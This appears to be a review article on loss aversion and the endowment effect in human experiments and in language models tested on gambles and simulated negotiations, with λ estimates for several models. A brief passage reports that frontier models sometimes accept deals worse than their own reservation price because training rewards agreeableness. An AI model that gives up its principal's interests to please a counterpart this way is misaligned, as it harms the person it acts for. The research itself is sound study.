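# Loss aversion and endowment-like behaviour in language-model negotiators

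## Reference points, loss aversion and the endowment effect in people

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. A person who refuses a coin toss that pays $110 on heads and costs $100 on tails is probably loss averse, because the bet is worth $5 on average but the smaller possible loss outweighs the larger possible gain for them. The endowment effect is the related tendency to value a thing more because one owns it. Both depend on a reference point, the outcome against which a person judges a result to be a gain or a loss. A reference point can be a purchase price, last year's wage or the other side's last offer.

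Psychologists and economists have studied these habits in people since the 1970s, often in buying, selling and bargaining. Large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a text, have begun to do some of these tasks too. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, point to the trading platform Robinhood, which lets customers authorise AI agents to trade for them. Such a customer is the agent's principal, the person or firm it acts for. Because the models learned from human writing, they might well have picked up human habits about losses. Testing this requires a human measurement for comparison, and people vary more than the textbook figure suggests.

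### The value function

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risky options, in 1979. Earlier theory assumed that people care about their final wealth. Prospect theory has them care about changes from a reference point. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the value v of a change x this form:

v(x) = x^α, if x is zero or more

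v(x) = −λ(−x)^β, if x is less than zero

The reference point is x = 0. When the exponents α and β are below 1, each additional dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. The coefficient λ (lambda) multiplies only the value of losses. At λ = 1 a loss and an equal gain weigh the same, and at λ = 2 the loss weighs twice as much.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated these quantities from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who sat through three one-hour sessions of choices at a computer for a flat fee of $25. The median exponent was 0.88 on both sides, and the median λ was 2.25. With those numbers a gain of $100 has a value of about 57.5 and a loss of $100 a value of about −129.5. Someone with exactly this curve, who gave heads and tails equal weight, would want to stand to win about $251 before risking $100 on a coin toss. (The full theory also bends the probabilities, which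 matters most for long shots and near-certainties.)

The students wanted less than that. When they were asked directly about the coin toss, the median gain they required was $202 against a possible loss of $100, and $61 against a possible loss of $25. λ is a parameter of a fitted curve, not simply the ratio of dollars won to dollars lost in a bet that a person will just accept. Its size depends partly on the shape the researcher gives the rest of the curve, so two studies may report different values partly because they assumed different shapes.

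Another pair of problems in the same experiment isolates the effect of the reference point. The students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some larger sum. The second gamble's worst outcome was $30 lower, and the median student wanted a best outcome $62 higher to make up for it. Tversky and Kahneman also posed the problem with $70 added to every outcome, which removed the losses but kept the differences the same. The median student then wanted a best outcome only $29 higher to make up for a worst outcome $30 lower.

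### How large λ is

The figure of 2.25 became the standard estimate, and economists still use it in simulations, although it comes from 25 people whose pay did not depend on their choices. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combines 607 estimates from 150 articles that appeared between 1992 and 2017. It reports a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Marks and Vollberg and other researchers use this mean, rounded to 1.96, as the second benchmark when they test models.

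The estimates behind that average vary widely. An earlier version of the analysis, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), reported that the median of the raw estimates was 1.69, lower than the mean because a tail of very high values pulls the mean up. About 94% of the estimates were above 1. The paper also explains that an experiment can measure λ only if it offers gambles that mix a possible gain with a possible loss. When every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies all the options alike and drops out of the comparison. The paper left out studies of buying and selling prices, most of which were not designed to estimate λ, so the benchmark of 1.96 does not include results from the mug experiments that many people associate with loss aversion.

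Other ways of pooling the evidence give much lower estimates of λ. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart fitted a single model to the raw data from 17 published articles on mixed gambles and got an average λ of 1.31, according to Brown and colleagues. Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed the larger collection, using only lotteries with gains and losses of equal size and no ordering, and got a λ of 1.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss aversion. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), a study of decision biases in language models, lists 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07 side by side. A researcher can therefore find a model more or less loss-averse than people depending on which benchmark they choose.

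### Mugs, tokens and chocolate bars

Economists measure the endowment effect by comparing two prices. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the lowest price at which an owner will sell, and willingness to pay (WTP) is the highest price at which a non-owner will buy. Under standard theory, the two should be nearly equal for a cheap object such as a coffee mug, because owning one hardly changes a person's wealth.

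Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, tested the endowment effect in a series of small markets. In the first, 44 Cornell students began by trading tokens. The experimenters told each student privately how much cash a token would bring at the end, and the students traded almost exactly as theory predicts. Then every other student received a university mug, which sold for $6 in the bookstore, and the market reopened under nearly the same rules. Because chance had decided who got a mug, about half of the 22 mugs should have been traded. Over four rounds, the students made four, one, two and two trades. The median owner would sell for no less than $5.25, while the median buyer would pay no more than $2.25 in most rounds.

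The same students traded tokens without any such gap, which is evidence against explaining it by a habit of haggling, where sellers overstate their price and buyers understate theirs. In a further experiment with 59 students, Kahneman and colleagues also removed the incentive to bluff by drawing the price at random, so that nobody could influence it. The median selling price was $5.75 and the median buying price was $2.25. Students traded six mugs, where theory predicted between 14 and 15.

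They then separated the reluctance to sell from the reluctance to buy. An experiment with 77 students added a group of "choosers" to the sellers and buyers. Choosers owned no mug and stated, at each price, whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Choosers and sellers face the same final outcomes, since each goes home with either a mug or cash. Yet the median seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12, close to the median buyer's $2.87. This suggests that most of the effect comes from owners' reluctance to sell. Loss aversion accounts for the difference between sellers and choosers, because sellers count the mug as something to lose while choosers count it as something to gain. The ratio between their prices is roughly what a λ of 2 would produce.

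Kahneman and colleagues did not expect an endowment effect for goods that people hold only to resell, because the holder counts the trade as a single net amount. Someone who trades a five-dollar bill for six dollars, for example, does not feel the five dollars as a loss. A merchant with a warehouse of refrigerators is more like someone holding a token than a student holding a mug. If a model acting for that merchant prices the stock the same way whether buying or selling, it is doing what people in that position would probably do.

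People can also treat something as their own before they own it, which is called quasi-endowment or pseudo-endowment. In the usual example, an auction bidder who has held the highest bid for a while may start to think of the lot as hers, and then bid past her original limit to avoid losing it. *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining* describes a version for negotiations, in which the parties gain "virtual possession" of single terms as the talks go on, feel entitled to them, and value any later proposal less if it takes one back. The mug experiments suggest that the effect is weaker than that of real ownership. Kahneman and colleagues had the impression from informal pilots that a chance of getting a good, or a right to receive it later, affected people less than physically having it. Choosers in their experiments could take a mug without paying, but still priced it much as buyers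 did.

Kahneman and colleagues also had 35 pairs of students negotiate face to face instead of using sealed price lists. One student in each pair had a ticket worth $3 to its owner, and the partner could redeem the same ticket for $5. These two sums are the students' reservation prices, the worst prices they would accept. The range between them is the bargaining zone, and any price inside it leaves both students better off. Twenty-nine pairs struck a deal, at an average price of $4.09, and the other six ended in impasse, meaning no deal.

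The same pairs then bargained over a bar of Swiss chocolate that one of them had won in a simple game. Chance alone should have produced 17 or 18 sales, but there were seven. The potential buyers had more cash by then, which should have made sales more likely. Ownership seems to have raised the sellers' reservation prices so much that many pairs had no price both would accept.

### Negotiators with a gain frame or a loss frame

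In most negotiations, each side has its own idea of what counts as a loss, and the other side can try to change it. *Negotiating Rationally* (Neale and Bazerman, 1992) lists five possible reference points for someone negotiating the salary for a new job: the current salary, the company's first offer, the least the candidate would accept, a guess at the most the company would pay, and the candidate's opening request. In the book's example, a worker who earns $15 an hour asks for $19 and is offered $17. The offer is a gain of $2 relative to the current wage but a loss of $2 relative to the request. On Tversky and Kahneman's median curve, the gain has a value of about +1.8 and the loss about −4.1.

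Loss aversion is one reason to expect a negotiator in the second frame of mind to yield less, since each concession adds to a loss. Attitude to risk is another. Accepting the current offer is safe and holding out is a gamble, and people tend to take a sure gain but gamble to avoid a sure loss. Neale and Bazerman illustrate this with a firm that has to decide how to save jobs. About 76% of managers chose a plan certain to save 2,000 of 6,000 jobs over a one-in-three chance of saving them all. About 22% chose the same plan when it was described as a certain loss of 4,000 jobs. Psychologists call a shift caused only by a change in description a framing effect.

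Neale and Bazerman had tested the prediction in 1985. Their participants played labour and management negotiators settling a five-issue contract. Half learned that any concession from their initial offer would be a loss to the people they represented, and the other half that any agreement better than the current contract would be a gain. The negotiators with the loss frame conceded less and reached fewer agreements than those with the gain frame, who also thought the outcomes were fairer. Their 1992 account gives the direction of these differences but not their size.

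Besides moving a reference point, the instructions in that experiment gave negotiators information about what their constituents wanted. A negotiator who was told that concessions were losses to her constituents may have held firm out of duty to them. The design cannot separate this effect from that of the shifted reference point. The ambiguity is greater with a language model, which may know nothing about its principal's wishes beyond such a sentence.

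A second design comes closer to changing only the wording. The participants were wholesalers negotiating the sale of refrigerators for $8,000, a price fixed by company policy, to a buyer who wanted $2,000 worth of shipping, financing and other expenses included. Some were told to maximise net profit, starting from $6,000, and others to minimise expenses, starting from $2,000. Each dollar cut from expenses adds a dollar of profit, so the two tasks are arithmetically the same. Those focused on profit conceded more and completed significantly more deals, which gave them the higher total profit, but those focused on expenses made more on each deal they closed. A loss frame can therefore lead to fewer but more profitable deals, and whether that helps a negotiator overall depends on how many other deals are available.

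Neale and Bazerman extend the idea to explain why buyers often do better than sellers in laboratory markets where the two have equal power. They suggest that buyers see the money as something they give up, and so bargain from a loss frame. This fits poorly with the mug experiments, in which people were reluctant to sell but hardly reluctant to pay. The suggestion covers only freely interchangeable goods, where people attend to the dollars, and it may hold there. But it shows how easily one can attribute a loss frame to whichever side bargained harder after the fact.

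*Effects of gain-loss frames in negotiation* (1994), a later experiment with 107 undergraduates, varied both the participants' own frame and what they knew of their opponent's. When the opponent had a loss frame rather than a gain frame, participants saw them as more cooperative, demanded more and conceded less. Participants demanded less and conceded more when the opponent spoke in terms of gains rather than losses, especially if they already had a gain frame themselves. A negotiator can thus influence the other side's reference point by choice of words, which fits Neale and Bazerman's advice that managers present a proposal as something the other side stands to gain.

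It is less settled whether negotiators' past concessions affect how much they concede next. *Concession patterns in dyadic negotiations*, a registered report (a study whose plan is peer-reviewed before the main data are collected), compares loss aversion with two other accounts. Loss aversion predicts that people who have already conceded a lot will concede less from then on. The sunk-cost hypothesis predicts that past concessions commit people to further ones, and a strictly rational negotiator would ignore past concessions. A pilot with 166 people found that earlier concessions affect later behaviour.

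### The dispute over how general loss aversion is

David Gal and Derek Rucker reject the general principle that losses loom larger than gains, in an article that Collins discusses in *The case against loss aversion*. They object mainly that the mug experiments always pair losing the mug with taking action. Owners who are nearly indifferent will tend to keep what they have, so a market full of them produces few trades even without loss aversion. Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* traces Gal's doubts to his suspicion that the effect was just inertia. Gal and Rucker also cite work suggesting that sellers simply go by the market price. Inertia alone does not easily explain the size of the gap, since a person who is indifferent between a mug and $3 should not need $7 to part with it. But the case against a general principle also rests on other experiments.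 Eyal Ert and Ido Erev showed in six experiments that whether loss aversion appears in choices depends on the stakes and on which option preserves the status quo. Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart found it in gambles where gains ran up to $40 and losses only up to $20, but not when both covered the same range.

Defenders of loss aversion have partly conceded this. In the title of their 2020 reply, Mrkva and colleagues accepted that loss aversion "has moderators", conditions that strengthen or weaken it, but called reports of its death greatly exaggerated. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat their work, which Zeif and Yechiam made in 2022 with mixed results. They obtained the same result with the original procedure, but found no loss aversion for small amounts in five further studies with 2,001 participants, which presented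 gains and losses symmetrically and in random order.

People are loss-averse in some tasks and close to neutral in others, depending largely on the design of the task. A language model with a λ of 1.1 is far from Tversky and Kahneman's students, but similar to people in tasks with small, symmetrical stakes. A sound comparison therefore uses people who did the same task. Without one, a model's distance from 2.25 or 1.96 is little evidence of whether it is human-like.

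### Putting a language model into the same experiments

A researcher describes the gamble, the mug or the negotiation to the model in a prompt and records the answer. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so researchers repeat it in many separate sessions, with no memory carried between them. Marks and Vollberg had each model choose between a sure amount and an even gamble, with stakes from £0.20 to £12, and treated 30 separate runs per condition as 30 participants. *Mimicry without understanding* used 800 sessions, divided between OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Repeated sessions with one model all sample the same system, so agreement among them is not evidence of how a different model would answer.

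To run a negotiation, the researcher passes each of the model's offers to the other side, which may be a second model, a conventional program or a person, and returns the reply. De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, tested nine language models this way in a simulated freight market. A shipper and a carrier took turns naming a price, and neither could go beyond its price limit or take back a concession. If they had no deal after six turns each, the negotiation ended in an impasse.

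## What loss aversion predicts for a negotiator's offers

Loss aversion can make negotiators concede less or more, depending on how they regard leaving without a deal. Neale and Bazerman's negotiators with a loss frame conceded less than the others, which suggests that loss aversion can reduce concessions. A small worked example shows that it can also increase them.

### A seller who expects $90

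A carpenter can make a table for $60, a cost she pays only if she finds a buyer. Her last table fetched $90, and she judges every offer against that price. Call her cost c and her reference point r. A price p below r has this value for her:

(p − c) − mλ(r − p)

The first bracket is her profit, and the rest is her disappointment at getting less than r. The weight m sets how much gains and losses relative to r count compared with profit, and λ is the loss-aversion coefficient. A price above r adds a bonus instead, so the value of the deal to her is (p − c) + m(p − r).

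Suppose that failing to sell is worth exactly zero to her. Her reservation price p* is then the price whose value is also zero:

p* = (c + mλr) / (1 + mλ)

This is an average of her cost and her reference point, and it moves towards the reference point as mλ grows. Without a reference point (m = 0), she would sell for anything above $60. With m = 0.5, her limit is $70 if λ = 1 and $75 if λ = 2. At $75, her profit of $15 offsets a weighted shortfall of $15.

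A buyer values the table at $72. Any price between $60 and $72 would leave both buyer and seller better off in money. At λ = 1 they can still settle between $70 and $72, but at λ = 2 no price is acceptable to both, so they lose a joint gain of $12.

Most of the rise in her limit, the part from $60 to $70, occurs even at λ = 1, where losses and gains weigh the same. A seller who turns down a profitable offer may therefore care about a reference point without being loss averse. Loss aversion makes an extra dollar worth more to her below r = $90 (1 + mλ = 2) than above it (1 + m = 1.5). To detect this, an experimenter has to compare her behaviour on both sides of $90, for example by asking how much extra work she would do for one more dollar. She should be willing to do about a third more below $90 than above it.

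### What it costs to walk away

So far, walking away has counted as no loss for the carpenter. But if she was counting on a profit of $30, she is also disappointed when there is no deal. The value of no deal is then −mλ(r − c), which is −30 at λ = 2. Selling at $60 brings no profit and the same shortfall of $30, so its value is also −30, and her reservation price returns to $60. It is $60 for any m and λ, because the disappointment lowers the value of selling at $60 and the value of no deal by the same amount.

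Loss aversion can still affect how much risk she takes. Suppose a richer buyer offers $90 and she considers insisting on $100, at the risk that he leaves. Without a reference point, she compares a sure $30 with a chance of $40, so she should insist if the risk is below 25%. With r = $90 and λ = 2, the values are 30 for accepting, 45 for getting $100 and −30 for no deal, so she should insist only if the risk is below 20%. The table gives her limits under both ways of counting an impasse.

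| | No reference point | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No deal counts as zero** | | | |
| Reservation price | $60 | $70 | $75 |
| Highest risk she takes to get $100 instead of $90 | 25% | 33% | 33% |
| **No deal counts as losing the expected $30** | | | |
| Reservation price | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Highest risk she takes to get $100 instead of $90 | 25% | 25% | 20% |

Several formal theories of bargaining arrive at the softer negotiator. Shalev (1997), in *Loss Aversion and Bargaining*, uses nearly the same formula, with one coefficient (call it k) in place of mλ and no bonus above the reference point. At k = 0 there is no loss aversion. Shalev values the no-deal outcome against the same reference point as every other outcome, then applies John Nash's bargaining solution, which picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no deal. When two players divide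 a fixed sum and their reference points have settled, player 1 receives this share:

(1 + k₂) / (2 + k₁ + k₂)

Equally loss-averse players get half each. A player with k = 1 who faces one with k = 0 gets a third. Shalev's explanation is that a more loss-averse player finds the no-deal outcome less attractive and concedes more to reduce the risk of it.

An outcome is "settled" here if each side gets exactly what it expected and neither could do better by changing what the other expects. Without the second condition, a wide range of outcomes can persist. If both players have k = 1, any split that gives each of them between one third and two thirds matches the expectations that led to it, so a seller who has learned to expect a small share could keep getting one.

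Shalev gets the same division from Ariel Rubinstein's model, in which the players take turns making offers and the sum shrinks with each delay. Each player compares the shrunken sum with its value one round earlier. A player with k = 1 feels a 1% shrinkage as 2%, so loss aversion acts like impatience. Shalev thought the highest offer a player has received would be a more appealing reference point, but found the resulting game too hard to solve. In *Alternating offers bargaining with loss aversion*, Driesen, Perea and Peters (2012) used the highest offer a player has turned down as the reference point and constructed an equilibrium in which loss aversion is also a disadvantage.

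*Repeated bargaining with reference‐dependent preferences* (2011) makes the opposite assumption about impasse, that players prefer no deal to anything strictly below their current reference point. The carpenter behaves this way if failing to reach a deal is worth zero to her and mλ is very large, since her limit then approaches $90. Talks between such players can fail even when a deal would pay both of them.

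The effect of loss aversion also depends on what sets the reference point. Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues show in *Reference points in sequential bargaining* that loss aversion changes nothing in their alternating-offers model if players measure outcomes against what they could get elsewhere. Those outside options affect the division only when they are good enough to bind. If players measure outcomes against what they put into the common pot, a player who contributes more gets a larger share. In the laboratory, too, only binding outside options affected the division.

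Tests of language models usually fix the score for an impasse but not how the model treats it. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) and *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) both score an impasse as zero for each side. The model may not treat that outcome as neutral, particularly if its prompt describes a sale as the expected result. So a high λ in a model's choices between gambles does not by itself predict whether it will bargain hard or give in early.

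### When the reference point moves

The carpenter's reference point may move from $90 as she negotiates. Jehiel and Compte (2007), in *Bargaining with reference dependent preferences*, assume that earlier offers shift the parties' reference points, and show that this can lead to gradual concessions and delay. The loss from delay may persist even when waiting another round leaves the parties almost no worse off.

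A simple rule shows how this could happen. Suppose the carpenter's reference point moves halfway towards each offer after she answers it, λ = 2, and failing to reach a deal has a value of zero. The buyer offers $70. With the carpenter's reference point at $90, the offer's value is 10 − 20 = −10, so she refuses, and her reference point falls to $80. In the next round the buyer offers $71, only a dollar more. The value is now 11 − 9 = 2, so she accepts.

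Drift also changes the size of her own concessions. A buyer's offer of $70 leads her to concede more if she had expected a higher price, and less if she had expected a lower one. Suppose she opened at $100 and each time moves half the distance from her last offer to her reservation price. With r still at $90, her reservation price is $75 and her next concession is $12.50. After the $70 offer lowers r to $80, her reservation price is $70 and she concedes $15. A carpenter who had expected no profit (r = $60) would have conceded $20 before the offer. The offer raises her r to $65 and her reservation price to $62.50, so she concedes only $18.75.

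A buyer who faces the less hopeful carpenter has a reason to raise his offers in small steps, since a generous offer that she refuses makes every later deal more expensive. All of this assumes that she assigns a value of zero to failing to reach a deal. If she instead feels that failure as a loss relative to the same moving reference point, her reservation price stays at $60 throughout.

When a negotiation covers several terms, drift can lead a negotiator to reject an offer that is better for her than the one she has just proposed. *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining* gives an example with two terms. The other side's new offer is slightly worse for her than its previous one on the first term but much better on the second. By her original preferences, the new offer is better than her own latest proposal, but she rejects it because she already regards the earlier figure on the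 first term as hers.

The paper also reports an experiment from April 2005, in which 42 students negotiated a tenancy contract with a software agent. The agent included an elevator in every offer to some students and in no offer to others. A second landlord then offered all of them the same contract, and they stated what change in the monthly rent would make up for losing the elevator. The average was 12.9 for students whose offers had always included an elevator and 4.9 for those whose offers never had. Two other groups did the same with a balcony, and their averages were 31.3 and 3.9 respectively.

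Both differences are in the direction the theory predicts and are statistically significant at the 5% level. But the groups had only 7 to 14 members, and the students' pay did not depend on their choices. The two balcony groups also priced the elevator quite differently, at 28.5 and 15.2, although the theory predicts no difference. That gap was not significant, but it shows how noisy such small groups are. The experiment makes drift plausible but does not establish how large it is.

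### Four explanations for the same offers

Slow concessions are weak evidence of loss aversion, because they can also arise without it. In *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games*, Compte and Jehiel (2004) show that bargainers have good reason to concede gradually, even if they are not loss averse, when either side can break off the talks and each concession improves what the other side would then receive. A concession would do this if, for example, an arbitrator settled failed talks by splitting the difference between the last two offers.

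A language model in the carpenter's position could make the same firm or yielding offers for at least four reasons: loss aversion, anchoring, deliberate tactics, or obedience to a target price in the prompt. An experimenter can tell these apart only by changing something that affects one and not the others.

If the negotiator is loss averse, moving the reference point should change its choices even when every payoff in money stays the same. The choice between a sure $90 and a risky $100 gives a precise test if an impasse feels like a loss. With a loss-aversion coefficient of λ = 2 and a reference point of r = $90, the carpenter accepts up to a 20% risk of impasse. If she had expected $110, all three outcomes would be losses, λ would multiply them all equally, and her limit would return to 25%. Ordinary risk aversion could also make her cautious, but it would not make her limit change with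 her expectations.

An anchor is a number that draws later estimates and offers towards it. The other side's opening offer can be both an anchor and a reference point. Kristensen and Garling (2000), in *Anchor points, reference points, and counteroffers in negotiations*, assume that negotiators form a counteroffer by adjusting from an anchor, but perceive the offers they receive as gains or losses relative to a reference point. A test can separate anchoring from loss aversion by using a number that nobody could feel entitled to. If the carpenter's prompt mentions the table's stock number, and her offers are higher when that number is 90 than when it is 40, anchoring is the likely cause, because loss aversion does not predict that a stock number would matter.

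A seller with a cost of $60 may refuse $72 as a deliberate tactic, because she thinks she can get $80. *Winning a battle but losing the war* cites evidence that a first offer shifts both the counteroffer and the outcome in favour of whoever made it, so a high opening can be sound bargaining. Bergemann and colleagues had five frontier models play 15,000 negotiations against one another. The most successful model opened far from its own limit, then conceded in measured steps, and it obtained both the largest share of the gains and the highest rate of deals. Among buyers, a cautious style that conceded quickly did worst on both measures.

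An experimenter can test whether a seller is refusing for tactical reasons by making a final offer of $72 in a last round, with no later dealings to protect. A tactical seller should accept. The carpenter with λ = 2 still refuses if she values an impasse at zero, but accepts if she feels an impasse as a loss. The last round therefore detects only the loss aversion that makes a seller hold out. Detecting the kind that makes her yield requires the test with the risky $100.

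A language model may hold out for $90 simply because its prompt told it to aim for $90. Offers based on a target can look human even when a simple rule produces them. One of the conventional programs in de Avila-Armenta and colleagues' freight market starts from a fixed opening close to its target and makes concessions that shrink by a constant factor. For example, a seller that opened at $90, first conceded $8 and then halved each later concession would ask for $90, $82, $78 and $76, and would never go below $74. It would look increasingly reluctant to give ground, even though its rule contains no term for losses.

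The program's acceptance rule is more flexible than its offers. On its last turn it accepts any offer above its hard limit, so with a limit of $60 it would accept $72. A language model has no such rule unless the prompt supplies one, and it may treat its target as a limit. Comparing its behaviour above and below the $90 target will not show whether it is loss-averse, because any negotiator told to reach $90 has good reason to push hard below that price and relax above it.

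Giving the target and the reference point different values helps more. A researcher could write in the prompt that the last table sold for $90 but the seller should aim for $80, and could add that the principal welcomes any price above $60. If the offers then follow the $80 target, or soften once the prompt includes that permission, obedience explains them better than loss aversion does. If the offers stay tied to the $90 sale, that suggests the sale price is acting as a reference point, provided the stock-number test has made anchoring unlikely.

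Language models sometimes concede more than the carpenter's formula predicts. The carpenter, who expects $90, would not sell below $60 under either way of counting an impasse. But Bergemann and colleagues found that frontier models sometimes accept deals worse than their own reservation price, and fail to walk away when no profitable deal exists. The researchers attribute these failures to training that rewards fluency and agreeableness.

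## Loss aversion in models' choices between gambles

Gambles are a simpler test of loss aversion than negotiations, because the experimenter sets the odds and payoffs and there is no opponent to predict. Most models that choose consistently in these tests have a λ close to 1, so they weigh losses and gains about equally. Much higher and lower values mostly come from models whose choices the fitted curve describes poorly, or from fits that reached the limits of the permitted range.

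### Turning choices into a value of λ

In the usual experiment, the model accepts or refuses an even chance of winning an amount G or losing an amount L. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, varied both amounts from $5 to $14 in steps of a dollar, which makes 100 gambles. They then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for the probability that the model accepts:

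P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a + b·G + c·L

The coefficient b is the effect of an extra dollar of possible gain, and c is the effect of an extra dollar of possible loss, which should be negative. A chooser who values the gamble at G/2 − λL/2 reacts λ times as strongly to the loss as to the gain, so

λ = −c / b

Suppose the fit gives b = 0.10, c = −0.20 and a = 0, so λ is 2. With $10 at risk, this chooser accepts half the time if the possible gain is $20, about 35% of the time if it is $14, and about 73% of the time if it is $30. If b and c were both ten times as large, λ would still be 2, but the chooser would almost never accept the $14 gamble. λ therefore locates the boundary between accepting and refusing but does not measure how sharp it is.

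The constant a captures a general reluctance or eagerness to gamble. With a = −0.5, the chooser in the example wants $5 more than before, so $25 instead of $20 when $10 is at risk. Tak and colleagues call this an "entry fee". Unlike the effect of λ, it is the same whatever the size of the loss.

As with people, choices that involve only losses cannot identify a model's λ. For example, a model might choose between losing $5 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $12. The values are −5λ and −6λ, so the sure loss is better for any positive λ. A higher λ widens the gap between these values, which makes the choice more predictable. A general tendency to choose more consistently would have the same effect on predictability, and the data cannot distinguish the two explanations.

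It is equally hard to estimate λ for a model that refuses every gamble. The most favourable gamble in Tak and colleagues' set offers a $14 gain against a $5 loss, so a model that refuses all 100 could have a λ of 3 or 30, or might refuse to gamble on any terms. Alibaba's Qwen3 refused all 100 when prompted to act afraid.

Perfectly consistent choices cause a milder version of the same problem. In Marks and Vollberg's stock-trading task, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano bought whenever the possible rise was larger than the possible fall and never bought when they were equal. The fitted λ was 1.106, but any value slightly above 1 would have produced the same choices, so Marks and Vollberg do not interpret it.

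### GPT-4 in 2024

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, had nine models each compare a gamble with seven sure amounts. The point at which a model switched between the two showed how much it valued the gamble. Before fitting any curve, the researchers checked that the answers were coherent. For example, a model that prefers a sure $60 to a gamble should also prefer a sure $70. Seven of the nine models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, failed this check too often to continue.

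GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed, and both showed weaker loss aversion than people. But the prompt stated the expected value (the average payoff over many plays), such as −$95 for a 10% chance of losing $50 and a 90% chance of losing $100. A model could seem free of loss aversion just by comparing that figure with the sure amounts.

In later experiments by Tak and colleagues and by Marks and Vollberg, the model has to work out the expected value itself, which makes the task harder to pass by copying a number. Models have also improved enough that researchers can now compare many of them on the same gambles.

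### Nine models in June 2026

The widest set of λ estimates comes from Marks and Vollberg, who tested nine chat models in June 2026. In each run, a model made 90 choices. A third were between a certain zero and a mixed gamble, which had a possible gain and a possible loss. The rest involved only gains or only losses. The gain in the mixed gambles was between about half and three times the loss. Marks and Vollberg estimated λ from the mixed gambles alone, using a value function that can curve by different amounts for gains and losses.

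The table shows their estimates of λ, along with how often each model took the gamble in all three kinds of choice.

| Model | λ | Gamble had the higher expected value | Gamble had the lower expected value | Expected values were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 83% | 54% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | 73% | 21% | 23% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | 97% | 6% | 26% |
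| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | 94% | 10% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | 99% | 3% | 28% |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | 97% | 9% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | 84% | 11% | 32% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | 32% | 23% | 11% |

GPT-4o mini has the lowest estimate of loss aversion and Llama 4 Maverick the highest, but the curves fit these two models worst. GPT-4o mini took more than half of the gambles that were worse than the alternative. Llama 4 Maverick refused most gambles whether they were good or bad, and every curve based on money predicted its choices less well than its overall rate of gambling did, so its estimate of 1.59 is poor evidence that it weighs a loss 59% more than a gain. The estimates for the other seven models are between 1.03 and 1.19, far below Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25.

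Even Claude Sonnet 4.5's λ of 1.19 overstates how much extra gain it needed at larger stakes. Its fitted curve bends slightly more for losses than for gains, which offsets much of the effect of λ. On this curve, it would need a possible gain of about £10.50 to risk £10. A person with Tversky and Kahneman's median values would need about £25.

Marks and Vollberg examined GPT-5 nano and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 more closely. They presented each gamble in a separate prompt, then with the model's earlier answers in view, and finally with all the gambles in one list. Kimi's λ rose from 1.07 to 1.18 and then 1.28, while GPT-5 nano's stayed between 1.00 and 1.04. (These figures differ slightly from those in the table because they come from a simpler curve fitted to all the choices.) Kimi's loss aversion was weak but measurable, and it depended on what else was in the prompt.

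### What models report feeling about losses

The results were different when Marks and Vollberg asked the same models how winning or losing an amount would feel, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). When each amount appeared in its own prompt, eight of the nine models rated gains as more intense than equal losses. The ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, did so only for amounts above about £2. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale, but losses of that size only about halfway from zero to the bottom. People who did a similar task rated gains and losses as about equally intense.

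These ratings are text that a model produces on request, not evidence that it feels anything. They also predict its choices poorly. Gemini took only 6% of the gambles with the lower expected value, although one would expect it to accept many losing gambles based on its ratings.

Part of the gap comes from how the questions are asked. A choice between gambles always shows at least two outcomes side by side, while a request for a single rating shows one. When GPT-5 nano and Kimi rated all the amounts in one list, their ratings became nearly proportional to the money, and they no longer rated gains as more intense than losses. In 25 of its 30 runs, GPT-5 nano returned the amounts themselves as ratings, +12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing £12. The models may therefore work out values afresh from each prompt, rather than having one set for feelings and another for choices.

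Marks and Vollberg also tested whether a model's own ratings, which it could still see, would explain its next choices. For GPT-5 nano, the ratings explained the choices much less well than the amounts of money did. For Kimi, the ratings did better than a single money-based curve for all 30 runs, but not better than a separate curve for each run. So, at least for these models, a negotiator's statement that a loss would be painful is weak evidence about what it will accept.

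### Reasoning and conversational models

Reasoning models are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. Qwen3 can answer with or without these steps, so the two modes can be compared within the same model. Tak and colleagues found λ close to 1 for the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions with reasoning switched on. They also tested several models without reasoning and often got unstable fits. In some cases the coefficient for losses was positive, so a larger possible loss made the model more likely to accept. With b = 0.10 and c = +0.05, for example, the formula would give λ = −0.5. Such a value means that the model was not responding sensibly to the task, not that it had a taste for losses.

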